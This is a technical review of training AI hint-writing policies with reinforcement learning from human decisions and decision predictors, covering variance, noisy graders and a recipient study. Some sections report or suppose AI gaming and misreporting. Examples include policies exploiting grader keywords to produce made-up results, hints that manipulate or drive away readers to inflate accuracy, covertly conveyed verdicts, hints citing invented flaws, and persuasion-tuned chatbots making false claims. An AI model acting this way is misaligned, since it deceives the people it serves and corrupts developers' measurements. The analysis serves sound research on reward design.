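The result, called the *advantage*, replaces $Y-b$. If five of eight recipients decide correctly, the explanations they received each get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three each get −1.29.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the update for a group of right-or-wrong rewards is the average $s$ of the rewarded explanations minus the average $s$ of the others, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is therefore zero when every reward in the group is the same and largest when the rewards are evenly split.

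When a program grades a model's answers to a math problem, a group with both right and wrong answers shows that the model can solve the problem but doesn't always, so there is something to learn. When the rewards come from human decisions, a mix of right and wrong decisions is almost no evidence that the explanations differ. If people decide correctly 60% of the time after seeing a hint, eight copies of that hint would produce mixed results more than 98% of the time, and the algorithm would then favor some copies over others.

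### Two explanations, one recipient each

The smallest possible group has two explanations. Suppose their true accuracies are 70% and 60%, and one person sees each.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the better explanation's recipient is right | 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% |
| Only the worse explanation's recipient is right | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% |
| Both right or both wrong | 0.42 + 0.12 = 54% |

Tied pairs give GRPO no training signal. In the remaining 46% of pairs, one explanation gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, and in about four out of ten of those the worse explanation gets the +1. Across all pairs, including ties, the better explanation's advantage averages 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, which equals the gap in accuracy, but the standard deviation is 0.67. It takes about 180 pairs, or 360 decisions, for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

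When ten people see each explanation instead of one, the better explanation scores higher about 60% of the time and the worse one about 24%. This result is clearer, but it takes 20 decisions. Using the same 20 decisions on ten separate pairs, with the same true gap and one person per explanation, would give an equally precise average difference in scores.

Training on single decisions can work even when noise far exceeds the true spread of rewards in a group, because the noise averages out over many groups and the differences between explanations remain. In the running example, where the standard deviation between explanations is 5 points, chance and differences between recipients contribute about 86 times as much variance as the explanations do. Even so, if half the hints in a batch of 400 decisions quote the post, and quoting adds 5 points to accuracy, the batch has about an 85% chance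 of pushing the policy toward quoting. *Learning to Present* treats learning as unreliable once noise exceeds the true spread. Training on single decisions would fail this standard by a wide margin, but the standard applies to one group at a time.

The averaging fails if the policy changes too much based on too little evidence. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of small groups to genetic drift, in which a gene spreads or disappears by chance in a small population. In its model, a way of answering that reaches zero probability can't return, because the policy never produces it again and so never gets a reward for it. Bad luck could thus eliminate a useful style of hint. A lower learning rate reduces this risk, but training then requires more decisions.

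### Where to spend the decisions

Suppose a developer can afford $N$ decisions per update. They can go to $n$ cases, with $G$ explanations per case and $k$ recipients per explanation, so that $N = nGk$. If each decision comes from a different person and the baseline is already known, the variance of the update has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{case}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{expl}}}{nG} + \frac{V_{\text{dec}}}{nGk} = \frac{1}{N}\left(Gk\,V_{\text{case}} + k\,V_{\text{expl}} + V_{\text{dec}}\right).$$

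$V_{\text{case}}$ arises because different cases require different changes to the policy. $V_{\text{expl}}$ arises because the policy could have written other explanations for the same case. $V_{\text{dec}}$ arises because another recipient might have decided differently. Adding recipients for the same explanation reduces only $V_{\text{dec}}$, while adding cases reduces all three. For a fixed number of decisions, the variance is therefore lowest with one explanation per case and one decision per explanation.

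Choi and colleagues proved the two-part version of this for automatic graders, which have no recipients. They then tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the total number of outputs fixed and generating either one output per prompt or eight per prompt for an eighth as many prompts. Eight per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains. Both arrangements used baselines computed beforehand from separate outputs, so the test isolates the effect of having more prompts but doesn't count the outputs needed to compute a baseline.

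With human decisions, the ordering stays the same but the differences shrink, because $V_{\text{dec}}$ is by far the largest part of the variance and depends only on the total number of decisions. In units of the squared length of $s$, treated as constant, $V_{\text{dec}}$ is about 0.215 in the running example, while $V_{\text{case}}$ and $V_{\text{expl}}$ together are at most 0.0025. The table shows the worst-case increase in variance.

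| Explanations per case | Decisions per explanation | Increase in variance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 8 | 1 | 8% |
| 8 | 10 | 91% |

A developer who has few cases with known answers can therefore use each one for eight or ten explanations with little loss. But if an automatic grader always gives the same output the same mark, $V_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, and using eight outputs per prompt could multiply the variance by eight in the worst case.

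Two other works support collecting single judgments. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that when labels are expensive and examples are cheap, labeling many examples once is better than labeling a few examples several times, provided the workers are good enough. That work concerned ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce labels. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) examines whether to spend a fixed budget on more accurate rewards or on more rewards. The answer depends on whether the noise variance falls faster or slower than the price rises. Averaging $k$ independent decisions divides the variance by $k$ and multiplies the price by $k$, so this criterion favors neither option. The small terms for cases and explanations then favor single decisions.

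Asking recipients for a probability may be a better use of money. With the 35% saving from the earlier example, it would pay for itself unless it raised the cost of each decision by more than about half. However, the policy would learn to raise people's confidence as well as their accuracy.

GRPO estimates the baseline from the group's own outcomes, which makes small groups less efficient. When outcomes depend mostly on luck, a group of $G$ explanations provides only about as much information as $G-1$ decisions with a known baseline, so groups of two waste about half the decisions and groups of eight waste about an eighth. In the running example, using a baseline of 0.6 for every case would waste only about a tenth of the decisions, even though cases differ by 15 points, and it would work with one explanation per case.

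Results from automatically graded tasks conflict on group size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes work in which groups of two performed as well as groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that training fluctuated more with groups of two than with four or eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that the best size grew with the computing budget. None of these results settles what group size to use with human decisions, because the main constraint in all of them was computation, while here it is people's time.

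Dividing by the group's standard deviation is mostly harmless when each reward comes from a single decision. Near 60% accuracy, that standard deviation is usually close to 0.49, so the division roughly doubles every reward. It does more damage when each reward is an average over several people. If eight equally good hints each get 25 decisions, their averages will differ by about 10 points by chance, and the division turns these differences into full-sized advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division amplifies noise most where rewards vary least. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, and Bay and Yearick show that the algorithm then maximizes plain accuracy instead of giving extra weight to very easy and very hard cases.

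### Choosing cases that teach more

Training on some cases improves a policy more than training on others, and developers who use automatic grades save money by finding those cases. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model try each problem a few times, then used the remaining attempts on problems it got right only some of the time. This method matched GRPO's accuracy with, in the best case, about half as many outputs.

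The rule would fail if each reward came from a single human decision. If every hint on a post is useless and everyone guesses, accuracy is 50%, so the post would look maximally informative. Finding posts whose hints differ in usefulness requires measuring each hint separately, which can take hundreds of decisions per hint.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a closer parallel to explanations in *p1*. They trained one model to write system prompts, the standing instructions that a second model reads before each question, and rewarded each system prompt by the share of questions the second model then answered correctly. The same system prompt can be followed by a right or wrong answer, just as the same explanation can be followed by a right or wrong decision.

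Gao and colleagues found that training worked on a test of following precise instructions, where system prompts differed a lot. On 30 competition math problems, the reward stayed flat because chance variation in the answers was larger than the true differences between system prompts. This chance variation depended only on the total number of answers, not on how the answers were split between problems and repeated attempts.

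Adding math problems made training harder, which seems to contradict Choi and colleagues. Different system prompts worked best on different problems, so the prompts' average scores moved closer together as the number of problems grew. Training on two well-chosen problems produced a system prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests.

The two results are consistent because Gao and colleagues used a single system prompt for all the problems. An explanation policy writes a new hint for each case, so it can quote one post and describe the sentence structure of another. Gao and colleagues' warning applies to developers looking for a single set of instructions for writing hints.

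### How the accuracy gap sets the speed of learning

Rad and colleagues studied what happens when an automatic grader makes random mistakes. A grader can reward a bad answer (a *false positive*) or reject a good one (a *false negative*). *Youden's index* is the share of good answers it rewards minus the share of bad answers it rewards. Its symbol below is $J_Y$ rather than the usual $J$, which already stands for recipient accuracy.

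If $w$ is the share of bad answers the policy produces, then in the simplest version of their model of GRPO, $w$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J_Y}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J_Y$ is positive or zero, so the sign of $J_Y$ decides the direction of learning. If the grader rewards good answers more often than bad ones, bad answers die out. If it rewards both equally, nothing is learned, and if it rewards bad ones more often, the policy gets worse. The size of $J_Y$ sets the speed, and at 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

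Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly flipped some of the grader's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Youden's index | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
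| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, and false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same index. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether noisy training eventually catches up.

A decision outcome can be treated as a grader of this kind. Suppose people decide with 65% accuracy after helpful explanations and 55% after unhelpful ones. The grader then rewards 65% of helpful explanations and 55% of unhelpful ones, so Youden's index is the accuracy gap, 0.10. This mapping is an inference, since Rad and colleagues studied programs that check code. Real explanations also vary in helpfulness by degree. If their accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the better half averages about 8 points more than the worse half, which gives an index of about 0.08.

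According to the theory, learning from such outcomes would be about ten times slower than learning from a perfect judge of explanations. The number of decisions needed would grow by more than that, because the theory describes average progress and leaves out the random variation around it. When the gap is small, halving it halves the average progress per update but quadruples the number of decisions needed to keep random variation in the same proportion to progress. Lucky guesses also make most of the errors false positives, which are more harmful than false negatives.

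### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the grader's error rates, it is possible to adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. With a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the correction used by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, is

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

The denominator is Youden's index. In the example with 65% and 55%, a correct decision becomes a reward of 4.5 and a wrong one becomes −5.5. Helpful explanations then average exactly 1 and unhelpful ones exactly 0, as a perfect judge would score them. But the correction adds no information, because it multiplies the noise by ten along with the signal. Ordinary GRPO would cancel the correction by dividing by the standard deviation, so El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation without grading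 errors.

Rescaling can still help because many training setups include a *KL penalty*, which pulls the policy back toward the model it started from. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards but not of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, the policy settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, however long it trains. Rad and colleagues also found that final accuracy depends on noise when they added a penalty to their model, so their conclusion that noise affects only the speed of learning holds only without a penalty.

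El Mansouri and colleagues also tested an index of 0.1, the same as in the example, by flipping verdicts on school math problems. One small model's final accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 74.3% with clean rewards, and the correction raised it to 56.3%. Another scored 35.0% instead of 65.7%, and the correction recovered less than 4 points. Part of the damage may come from the training setup. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that restoring *clipping*, a standard limit on the size of each update, raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points in a short test.

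The error rates are hard to measure for explanations. El Mansouri and colleagues derive the sample size needed to guarantee a good estimate of the index. If the index is 0.1, estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 22,000 decisions on explanations already known to be helpful and as many on unhelpful ones. That is twice the number of decisions Shu and colleagues collected, and a developer who already knew which explanations were helpful would have less need for training. With Dr. GRPO, the correction amounts to weakening the KL penalty tenfold and raising the learning rate to match. Instead of estimating the index, a developer can try several penalty strengths and compare the resulting policies on new recipients. A weaker penalty also allows the policy to drift more by chance.

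### Errors that more data does not cure

In all these analyses, the errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good. *Systematic* errors depend on some other feature of the answer or the problem, so a policy can learn to produce them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately flawed grader. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "Certainly" made accuracy level off too early, at 64.3% according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. Rewarding any answer that contained "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%,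 as the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results. Few answers contained "python" at the start of training, so the grader's initial error rate would have given little warning.

Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern across their survey, with some exceptions. For example, one model collapsed when random errors affected 30% of questions. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used models from one family, Qwen.

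The experiments in this section used automatic graders, often with randomly generated errors added, and none used human recipients. Human decisions may be harder to learn from than these results suggest, because recipients' luck affects the reward for each explanation separately. In one study in the survey, flipping individual rewards did much more damage than flipping the rewards of whole groups together.

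Decision outcomes are safer than an automatic grader in one respect, because their average is the accuracy the developer wants to raise. A recipient who guesses right after a bad hint adds random noise, but the reward has no systematic error if the recipients and cases in training match those in deployment. If they don't match, the policy can learn the wrong thing.

Suppose 70% of the training posts are AI-written. A hint that persuades everyone to click "AI-written" gives 70% accuracy and beats an honest hint that gives 60%. If only half of later posts are AI-written, the persuasive hint's accuracy falls to 50%, while the honest hint may still give 60%.

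If visitors can leave a website without answering, a hint can also raise measured accuracy by driving away the less accurate ones. Suppose half the visitors are unsure and 50% accurate, and the others are 70% accurate. A confusing hint that drives away half of the unsure visitors raises measured accuracy from 60% to 63% without helping anyone. Counting a departure as a wrong answer would prevent this, but it would also penalize hints when visitors leave for other reasons. Replacing live decisions with a decision predictor adds the predictor's systematic errors.

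With more decisions, a policy learns to exploit errors like these more reliably. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a grader's reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect this. It proposes checking some outputs separately for correctness and using the results to correct the training signal. For explanations, the equivalent check is to test the policy periodically on new recipients and a realistic mix of cases, keeping track of everyone who saw a hint, including those who left.

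## Training on a model that predicts human decisions

Shu and colleagues trained their explanation policy on 1,130 posts, generating eight hints per post on each of three passes, or about 27,000 hints in total. With live rewards, a person would have had to read each hint and make a decision. Volunteers on the website made about 5,300 decisions a month, so one training run would have taken five months with one decision per hint and more than four years with ten. Each rerun with different settings would have taken just as long.

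Instead, they collected decisions first, fitted a decision predictor to them, and used it to score hints during training. This didn't save many decisions, since the 21,263 they collected are not far short of 27,000. But a predictor gives scores immediately, can be reused for any number of training runs, and gives a probability instead of a single right or wrong. However, its mistakes don't average out.

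### From recorded clicks to a reward

The decisions came from unpaid volunteers. Half of the texts they judged were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half were versions that GPT-5.4 wrote from summaries of those posts. Three language models each wrote a hint for every post, and Shu and colleagues kept two clearly different hints per post. The website prioritized the post-hint pairs with the fewest decisions, and each pair ended up with about four.

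Four decisions are almost useless for scoring one hint, but a predictor can pool decisions across similar hints. Suppose half the hints quote the post. There are then more than 10,000 decisions for hints with a quotation and as many for hints without one. If the decisions were independent, they would be enough to estimate the average difference between the two groups to within about 1.3 points. The predictor can learn from many features at once, including ones no researcher has named, and apply what it has learned to a new hint that nobody has read.

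Shu and colleagues fed each post and its hint to Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, and recorded the 5,120 numbers that make up its internal state at the last layer. They left Qwen unchanged because retraining a language model on so few decisions risks overfitting. A small neural network turns these numbers into the probability that a reader will click "AI-written". The predictor is the average of five such networks, each trained from a different random start.

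The networks learn probabilities even though every recorded click is all or nothing. Suppose a share $p$ of readers would click "AI-written" for a given pair, and the network outputs $f$. The training loss, called *cross-entropy*, is then on average

$$-p\ln f-(1-p)\ln(1-f),$$

which is lowest when $f=p$. One decision per pair is enough for this to hold, so a developer doesn't need to measure any single hint accurately.

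The predictor never sees who wrote the post. It predicts the click, and the training program compares that prediction with the correct answer. The predicted chance of a correct decision, $q$, is $f$ for an AI-written post and $1-f$ for a human-written one. The reward is

$$r=\max(1+\ln q,\,-5).$$

The lower limit hardly matters, because it applies only when $q$ is below 0.25%. The logarithm could matter more, but it probably made little difference in practice. Raising $q$ from 30% to 40% adds 0.29 to the reward, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds only 0.13, although both add 10 points to recipient accuracy. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of eight hints for the same post, which removes most of this distortion unless the eight hints differ a lot. Shu and colleagues list the logarithm as a limitation and suggest comparing it with the plain probability.

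The training objective also subtracts 0.001 for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the hint. For example, if the predicted accuracy is 60%, making the hint 100 tokens longer has to raise it to about 66% to offset the added penalty. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original Qwen model.

### Less variance, more bias

Write the predicted accuracy of a hint as $q(x,e)=p(x,e)+b(x,e)$, where $b$ is the predictor's error. If the reward is simply $q$, the average update is

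$$\mathbb{E}[q\,s]=\nabla_\theta J+\mathbb{E}[b\,s].$$

Live decisions don't have the second term, the predictor's error, but they add much noise from luck and from differences between recipients. The predictor removes that noise but leaves the second term, which stays the same size however many hints the policy writes. The baseline cancels any error that is equal for all hints about a post, so only errors that differ between those hints do harm.

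Training on a model's predictions can work better than training on single human decisions, even when the model predicts poorly. Suppose eight hints for one post have true accuracies that average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Picking the hint with the highest predicted score then gains 3.2 points of accuracy over an average hint. If one person read each hint instead, picking at random among the hints whose readers were right would gain only 0.4 points.

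But the chosen hint's predicted lead would average 15.9 points, about five times its true lead, because it is inflated in the same way as the top score among many explanations.

This example assumes that errors are independent across hints, which is optimistic. Suppose the models that wrote the original hints wrote longer ones for posts that were easy anyway. Long hints would then look better in the data than they are, and the predictor might overrate every long hint by 3 points. Each update would then push the policy toward longer hints.

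Some of the recorded data could help avoid this. Each post had two hints, and the one a visitor saw depended on how many decisions each hint already had, so comparing the two is close to a randomized experiment. However, the predictor also learns from comparisons between posts, where both the hint and the post change, and the fitting procedure does not favor comparisons within a post.

### How well the predictor works

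Shu and colleagues held out a fifth of the posts, with all their hints and decisions, and reported that the predictor got 71.0% of the held-out decisions right. A version trained on the posts alone got 60.8% right. They conclude that the predictor responds to the hint and doesn't just estimate how human the post sounds.

The drop of 10 points supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Hints also carry information about the posts they describe, which the predictor could use without learning how readers react to hints. For training, the predictor must be able to distinguish between two hints for the same post. A direct test would pick the hint with the higher predicted chance of an "AI-written" click for each held-out post, then check whether people who saw those hints clicked that button more often. The held-out fifth contains roughly 4,250 decisions, enough to detect an average difference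 of about 4 points.

The 71.0% is hard to explain. Shu and colleagues compare it with a maximum of 72.9%, which makes the predictor look nearly perfect. They calculated this maximum by taking the more common click for each pair of post and hint and counting how many of the recorded decisions agreed with it. They call the calculation in-sample, meaning that it uses the same decisions to find the majority and to test it. With only four decisions per pair, a majority can appear even where readers have no tendency.

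If every reader had flipped a coin, four decisions would split as follows.

| Split | Chance | Decisions that agree with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 to 2 | 37.5% | 50% |

The method averages 68.75% on coin flips and gave 72.9% on the real data, so most of the apparent predictability comes from the small samples.

The same reasoning gives a limit for new decisions. Suppose a share $0.5+d$ of readers favors one of the two buttons for a given pair. With four independent decisions, the in-sample figure is on average

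$$0.6875+1.5d^2-d^4.$$

Setting this equal to 0.729 gives $d=0.168$, so a predictor that knew the true majority for every pair would get about 67% of new decisions right. This assumes that all pairs are equally lopsided, which is the most favorable case. If lopsidedness varies between pairs, the limit is lower because the curve bends upward. In the extreme case where readers agree completely on 13% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the limit is 57%.

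The reported 71.0% is therefore about 4 points above the highest accuracy that seems possible. Chance in the held-out sample is unlikely to explain the gap, since the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.7 points if decisions are independent.

The *Brier score* shows the same problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the click, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Shu and colleagues report an in-sample minimum of 0.17 and a held-out score of 0.18. With four decisions per pair, the in-sample minimum is on average three quarters of the true minimum, which implies a true minimum of about 0.23, above the held-out score. This correction depends on the average number of decisions per pair, so an uneven spread of decisions would not explain the discrepancy unless pairs with more decisions were also unusually lopsided or balanced.

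The two figures may use different definitions of accuracy. The appendix defines accuracy by comparing each prediction with a single target click, but doesn't state how several decisions about one pair become one target. If the target was the majority click, 71.0% would be quite possible, since a perfect predictor would match the observed majority about 84% of the time, excluding ties, on pairs where people favor one option two-thirds of the time. In that case, 72.9% would be the wrong maximum to compare it with. Alternatively, some held-out decisions may have influenced training, for example if the researchers used them to decide when to stop.

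This calculation uses published averages and assumes that decisions about the same pair are independent. Shu and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers can check the calculation by using half the decisions on each pair to predict the other half. Until someone does, there is no good evidence that the predictor is close to the best possible, and the size of the drop without hints is also uncertain. The calculation does not bear on whether the trained hints help people, which Shu and colleagues tested separately with real recipients.

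### The test with real recipients

In the test, 693 website visitors made 7,455 decisions about 678 posts not used in training. Each visitor saw hints from one of four policies, all based on the same Qwen model. The first used the predictor described above. The second used the same method, but with a predictor fitted to 21,263 decisions that Qwen made while simulating a reader. The third wrote a hint followed by its own verdict, and was rewarded when the verdict was right. The fourth was trained on preference ratings, also from Qwen.

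A mixed-effects model adjusted the results for differences between people and posts.

| Source of the reward | People | Accuracy on human posts | Accuracy on AI posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of human decisions | 230 | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Predictor of AI decisions | 136 | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| The policy's own verdicts | 119 | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| AI preference ratings | 208 | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

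All three overall gaps are statistically significant, but most of the advantage comes from AI-written posts. On human-written posts, only the gap to the policy trained on preference ratings is significant.

The first two rows give the most informative comparison, since those policies differ only in whose decisions the predictor learned from. Qwen judged 76.4% of the posts correctly when it stood in for a reader, while people judged 51.3% correctly. Its decisions were also very regular, and the predictor fitted to them was almost perfect, with a Brier score of 0.04, but it modeled Qwen rather than human readers. Replacing human decisions with cheap simulated ones reduced variance much further, but the added bias lowered recipient accuracy by nearly 9 points.

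The first policy seems to have succeeded because readers could easily guess a verdict from the wording of its hints. For an AI-written post asking for help with a computer-engineering project, its hint mentioned "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". The three other policies pointed readers to features of the same post that sound human, such as emotional vulnerability and conversational phrases. For a human-written post about unemployment, the first policy's hint mentioned "grammatical awkwardness".

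In the third method, Qwen told the two kinds of post apart correctly 85.7% of the time on test posts. The policy may therefore have learned to convey its own verdict indirectly, which would raise readers' accuracy without teaching them what to look for. We can't tell from recipient accuracy alone whether this happened. Comparing accuracy on posts that the model judges wrongly would help, because a disguised verdict should make people less accurate there.

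The test also had no group that worked without a hint, so it doesn't show how many of the correct decisions (63.7%) people would have made anyway, or whether the weaker hints made decisions worse. The preference ratings came from an AI, so the result provides little evidence about human ratings. The comparison appears to rest on one trained policy per method, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

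Shu and colleagues attribute the uneven group sizes to random assignment, but with equal chances each group would have about 173 people, and a split as uneven as theirs would happen less than once in a billion tries. They may have used unequal chances or added some groups later, which would be mostly harmless. It would be worse if visitors had left before their first decision because of the hint they saw.

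Even so, this dropout probably can't explain the results. Suppose all four groups started with 230 people. The group with preference-trained hints would then have lost 22, and its accuracy would still have been only about 56% if all 22 had stayed and been right every time. The 94 people missing from the group whose predictor had learned from AI decisions would have needed an accuracy of about 76% to close the gap. Those who stayed made similar numbers of decisions in every group, from 10.2 to 11.6 on average.

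The standard errors look sound. The confidence interval for the best policy, 60.4% to 66.8%, is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be for independent decisions, so the model accounted for repeated decisions by the same people. It didn't allow the benefit of a policy to vary from post to post, but this matters little because there were 678 posts, shared by all groups. The test is good evidence that these hints led to better decisions than the alternatives on this task, however good the predictor is.

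### Other ways to stand in for the recipient

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to reduce the number of user studies. They searched hundreds of equally accurate machine-learning models for one that people could easily follow, measured by how long people took to work out what a model would predict. After each small study, they used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates untested values from similar tested ones, to predict the response time for every remaining model and how uncertain each prediction was. The next study tested a model whose predicted response time was short, uncertain or both.

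Each search took ten rounds, with seven or nine machine-learning researchers answering eight questions per round. Response times fell as the search went on, but the differences were not statistically significant. In an earlier pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, average response times for two models were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, a difference smaller than the standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. A full search with samples of that size would have cost around $1,000, and Lage and colleagues judged that differences between workers made it too expensive.

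They also ran simulations relevant to the tradeoff between variance and bias. They usually found a better model by measuring the right quantity on a few examples than by measuring a wrong one precisely. A noisy measure of the right quantity can therefore be better than a precise measure of a wrong one, if the precise one is far enough off.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, on the predictions of a simulated reader so that it would write paragraphs that state how sure it is, with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". The simulated reader used each paragraph to answer a related question and gave a probability for the answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, much like the reward Shu and colleagues used later.

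Band and colleagues used Claude 2 instead of human readers for up to 20,000 examples and trained smaller models to imitate its answers, so no human decisions went into training. They argued that this kind of reading is not hard, because the paragraph often states the possible answers and their probabilities. They added a KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the imitation.

They then tested the paragraphs on people, using 1,008 questions. Readers answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 59.6% for paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual. The improvement was in *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy, where the average gap was 12 points, compared with 40 for the factual model. Much of that difference arose because the factual model expressed no doubt and readers were told to take each paragraph literally. The same model before reinforcement learning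 is a fairer comparison because it already stated its confidence. Its gap was 16 points, and the confidence intervals for 12 and 16 overlap.

A simulated reader worked reasonably well here because people and Claude 2 had the same simple task of finding an answer and its probability in a text. But Qwen is a poor substitute for most readers in judging who wrote a post, because it does this well by using knowledge they lack.

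Training can also leave out the human reader and use only cases with known outcomes. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a model to pick out facts that add to an existing recommendation, such as findings in a radiology report that an AI system had not taken into account when it examined the X-ray. They estimated from past cases how much each set of facts would improve the decisions of someone who used it perfectly, and rewarded the model accordingly. But this reward may favor facts that real readers overlook or misunderstand.

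Their reward gives no credit for facts that don't appear in the source text, a safeguard that Shu and colleagues' reward lacks. Without it, a decision predictor may well give a high score to a hint about a made-up grammatical mistake in a human-written post, because the hint would push readers toward the right answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a related side effect when they used a model that predicts human responses to make chatbots more persuasive. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn of a new conversation, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies in one study and 20 in another, and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

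With two open models, this raised opinion change by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding a version of GPT-4o. But the share of the two models' claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The predictor had learned what changes people's minds, and the selection didn't penalize false claims.

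The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but the gain of 0.26 points was not significant. One likely reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so the models also learned to imitate features that hadn't contributed to the success. A predictor compares successful conversations with unsuccessful ones, so it has a better chance of finding what the successful ones have in common.

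With more advanced commercial models, selection changed persuasion by −0.08 points in the first study and +0.80 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the predictor less to choose from. Simple arithmetic supports this. If replies vary according to a bell curve, the expected gain from picking the best of $k$ is

$$c_k\times(\text{correlation of prediction with truth})\times(\text{spread of true effects}),$$

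where $c_k$ is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. Halving the spread halves the gain, while drafting 20 replies instead of 12 raises it by only 15%. A developer with a decision predictor may get little from it if the policy keeps writing nearly the same hint.

Selection is also safer than training. Choosing the best of 12 replies can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely as before, which limits the damage from errors in the predictor. Reinforcement learning can turn a phrase the model almost never used into one it uses in every hint. A developer who doubts the predictor could start by using it only to choose among hints, which also avoids the cost of training.

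### When the predictor needs fresh decisions

A predictor is most reliable for hints like those in its training data. Shu and colleagues fitted theirs to hints by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, then used it without updates to score hints by Qwen, which changed throughout training. The good result with real recipients shows that the predictor remained useful for three passes over 1,130 posts. Longer training or a weaker KL penalty would move Qwen's hints further from those the predictor was fitted to.

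In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured how much fresh data can help when rewards come from preference ratings. In their baseline, a 9-billion-parameter model wrote pairs of answers, raters chose between them, and the researchers fitted a reward model once. In their best method, the researchers updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, so raters always judged answers from the latest policy. This method matched the baseline's performance at 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000.

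Part of the gain came from choosing better pairs of answers for raters to compare. The reward model contained 100 small networks. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and raters compared the two for which the networks' predictions differed most. A developer could do something similar with the five networks that Shu and colleagues trained, by collecting human decisions on hints for which those networks' predictions differ.

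The tenfold saving may not carry over to decision outcomes. Another language model, trained on human ratings, simulated the raters and also judged the final answers. The thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation. Decision outcomes are probably noisier than these simulated preferences, and every update would have to wait for people to decide. Constant updating is also risky. Earlier versions of the method collapsed after a while, until Asghari and colleagues added a small positive amount to every reward signal.

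Refitting the predictor in a few rounds is more practical than updating it continuously. A developer who can collect 20,000 decisions could use half to fit the first predictor, train the policy for a while, then collect the rest in several batches on the policy's new hints. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that retrained from scratch on all the data after every 25,600 choices. It did better than fitting the reward model once, but not as well as continuous updating.

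Fresh decisions are also the only way to tell when the predictor needs refitting. The simplest check is to show the current policy's hints to new people and compare their accuracy with the predicted accuracy. If the predictor has come to overestimate accuracy by 5 percentage points, about 750 independent decisions give an 80% chance of detecting the error. About 190 give the same chance if the overestimate is 10 points. The same decisions can later be added to the training data, or used to correct the predicted average by prediction-powered inference.

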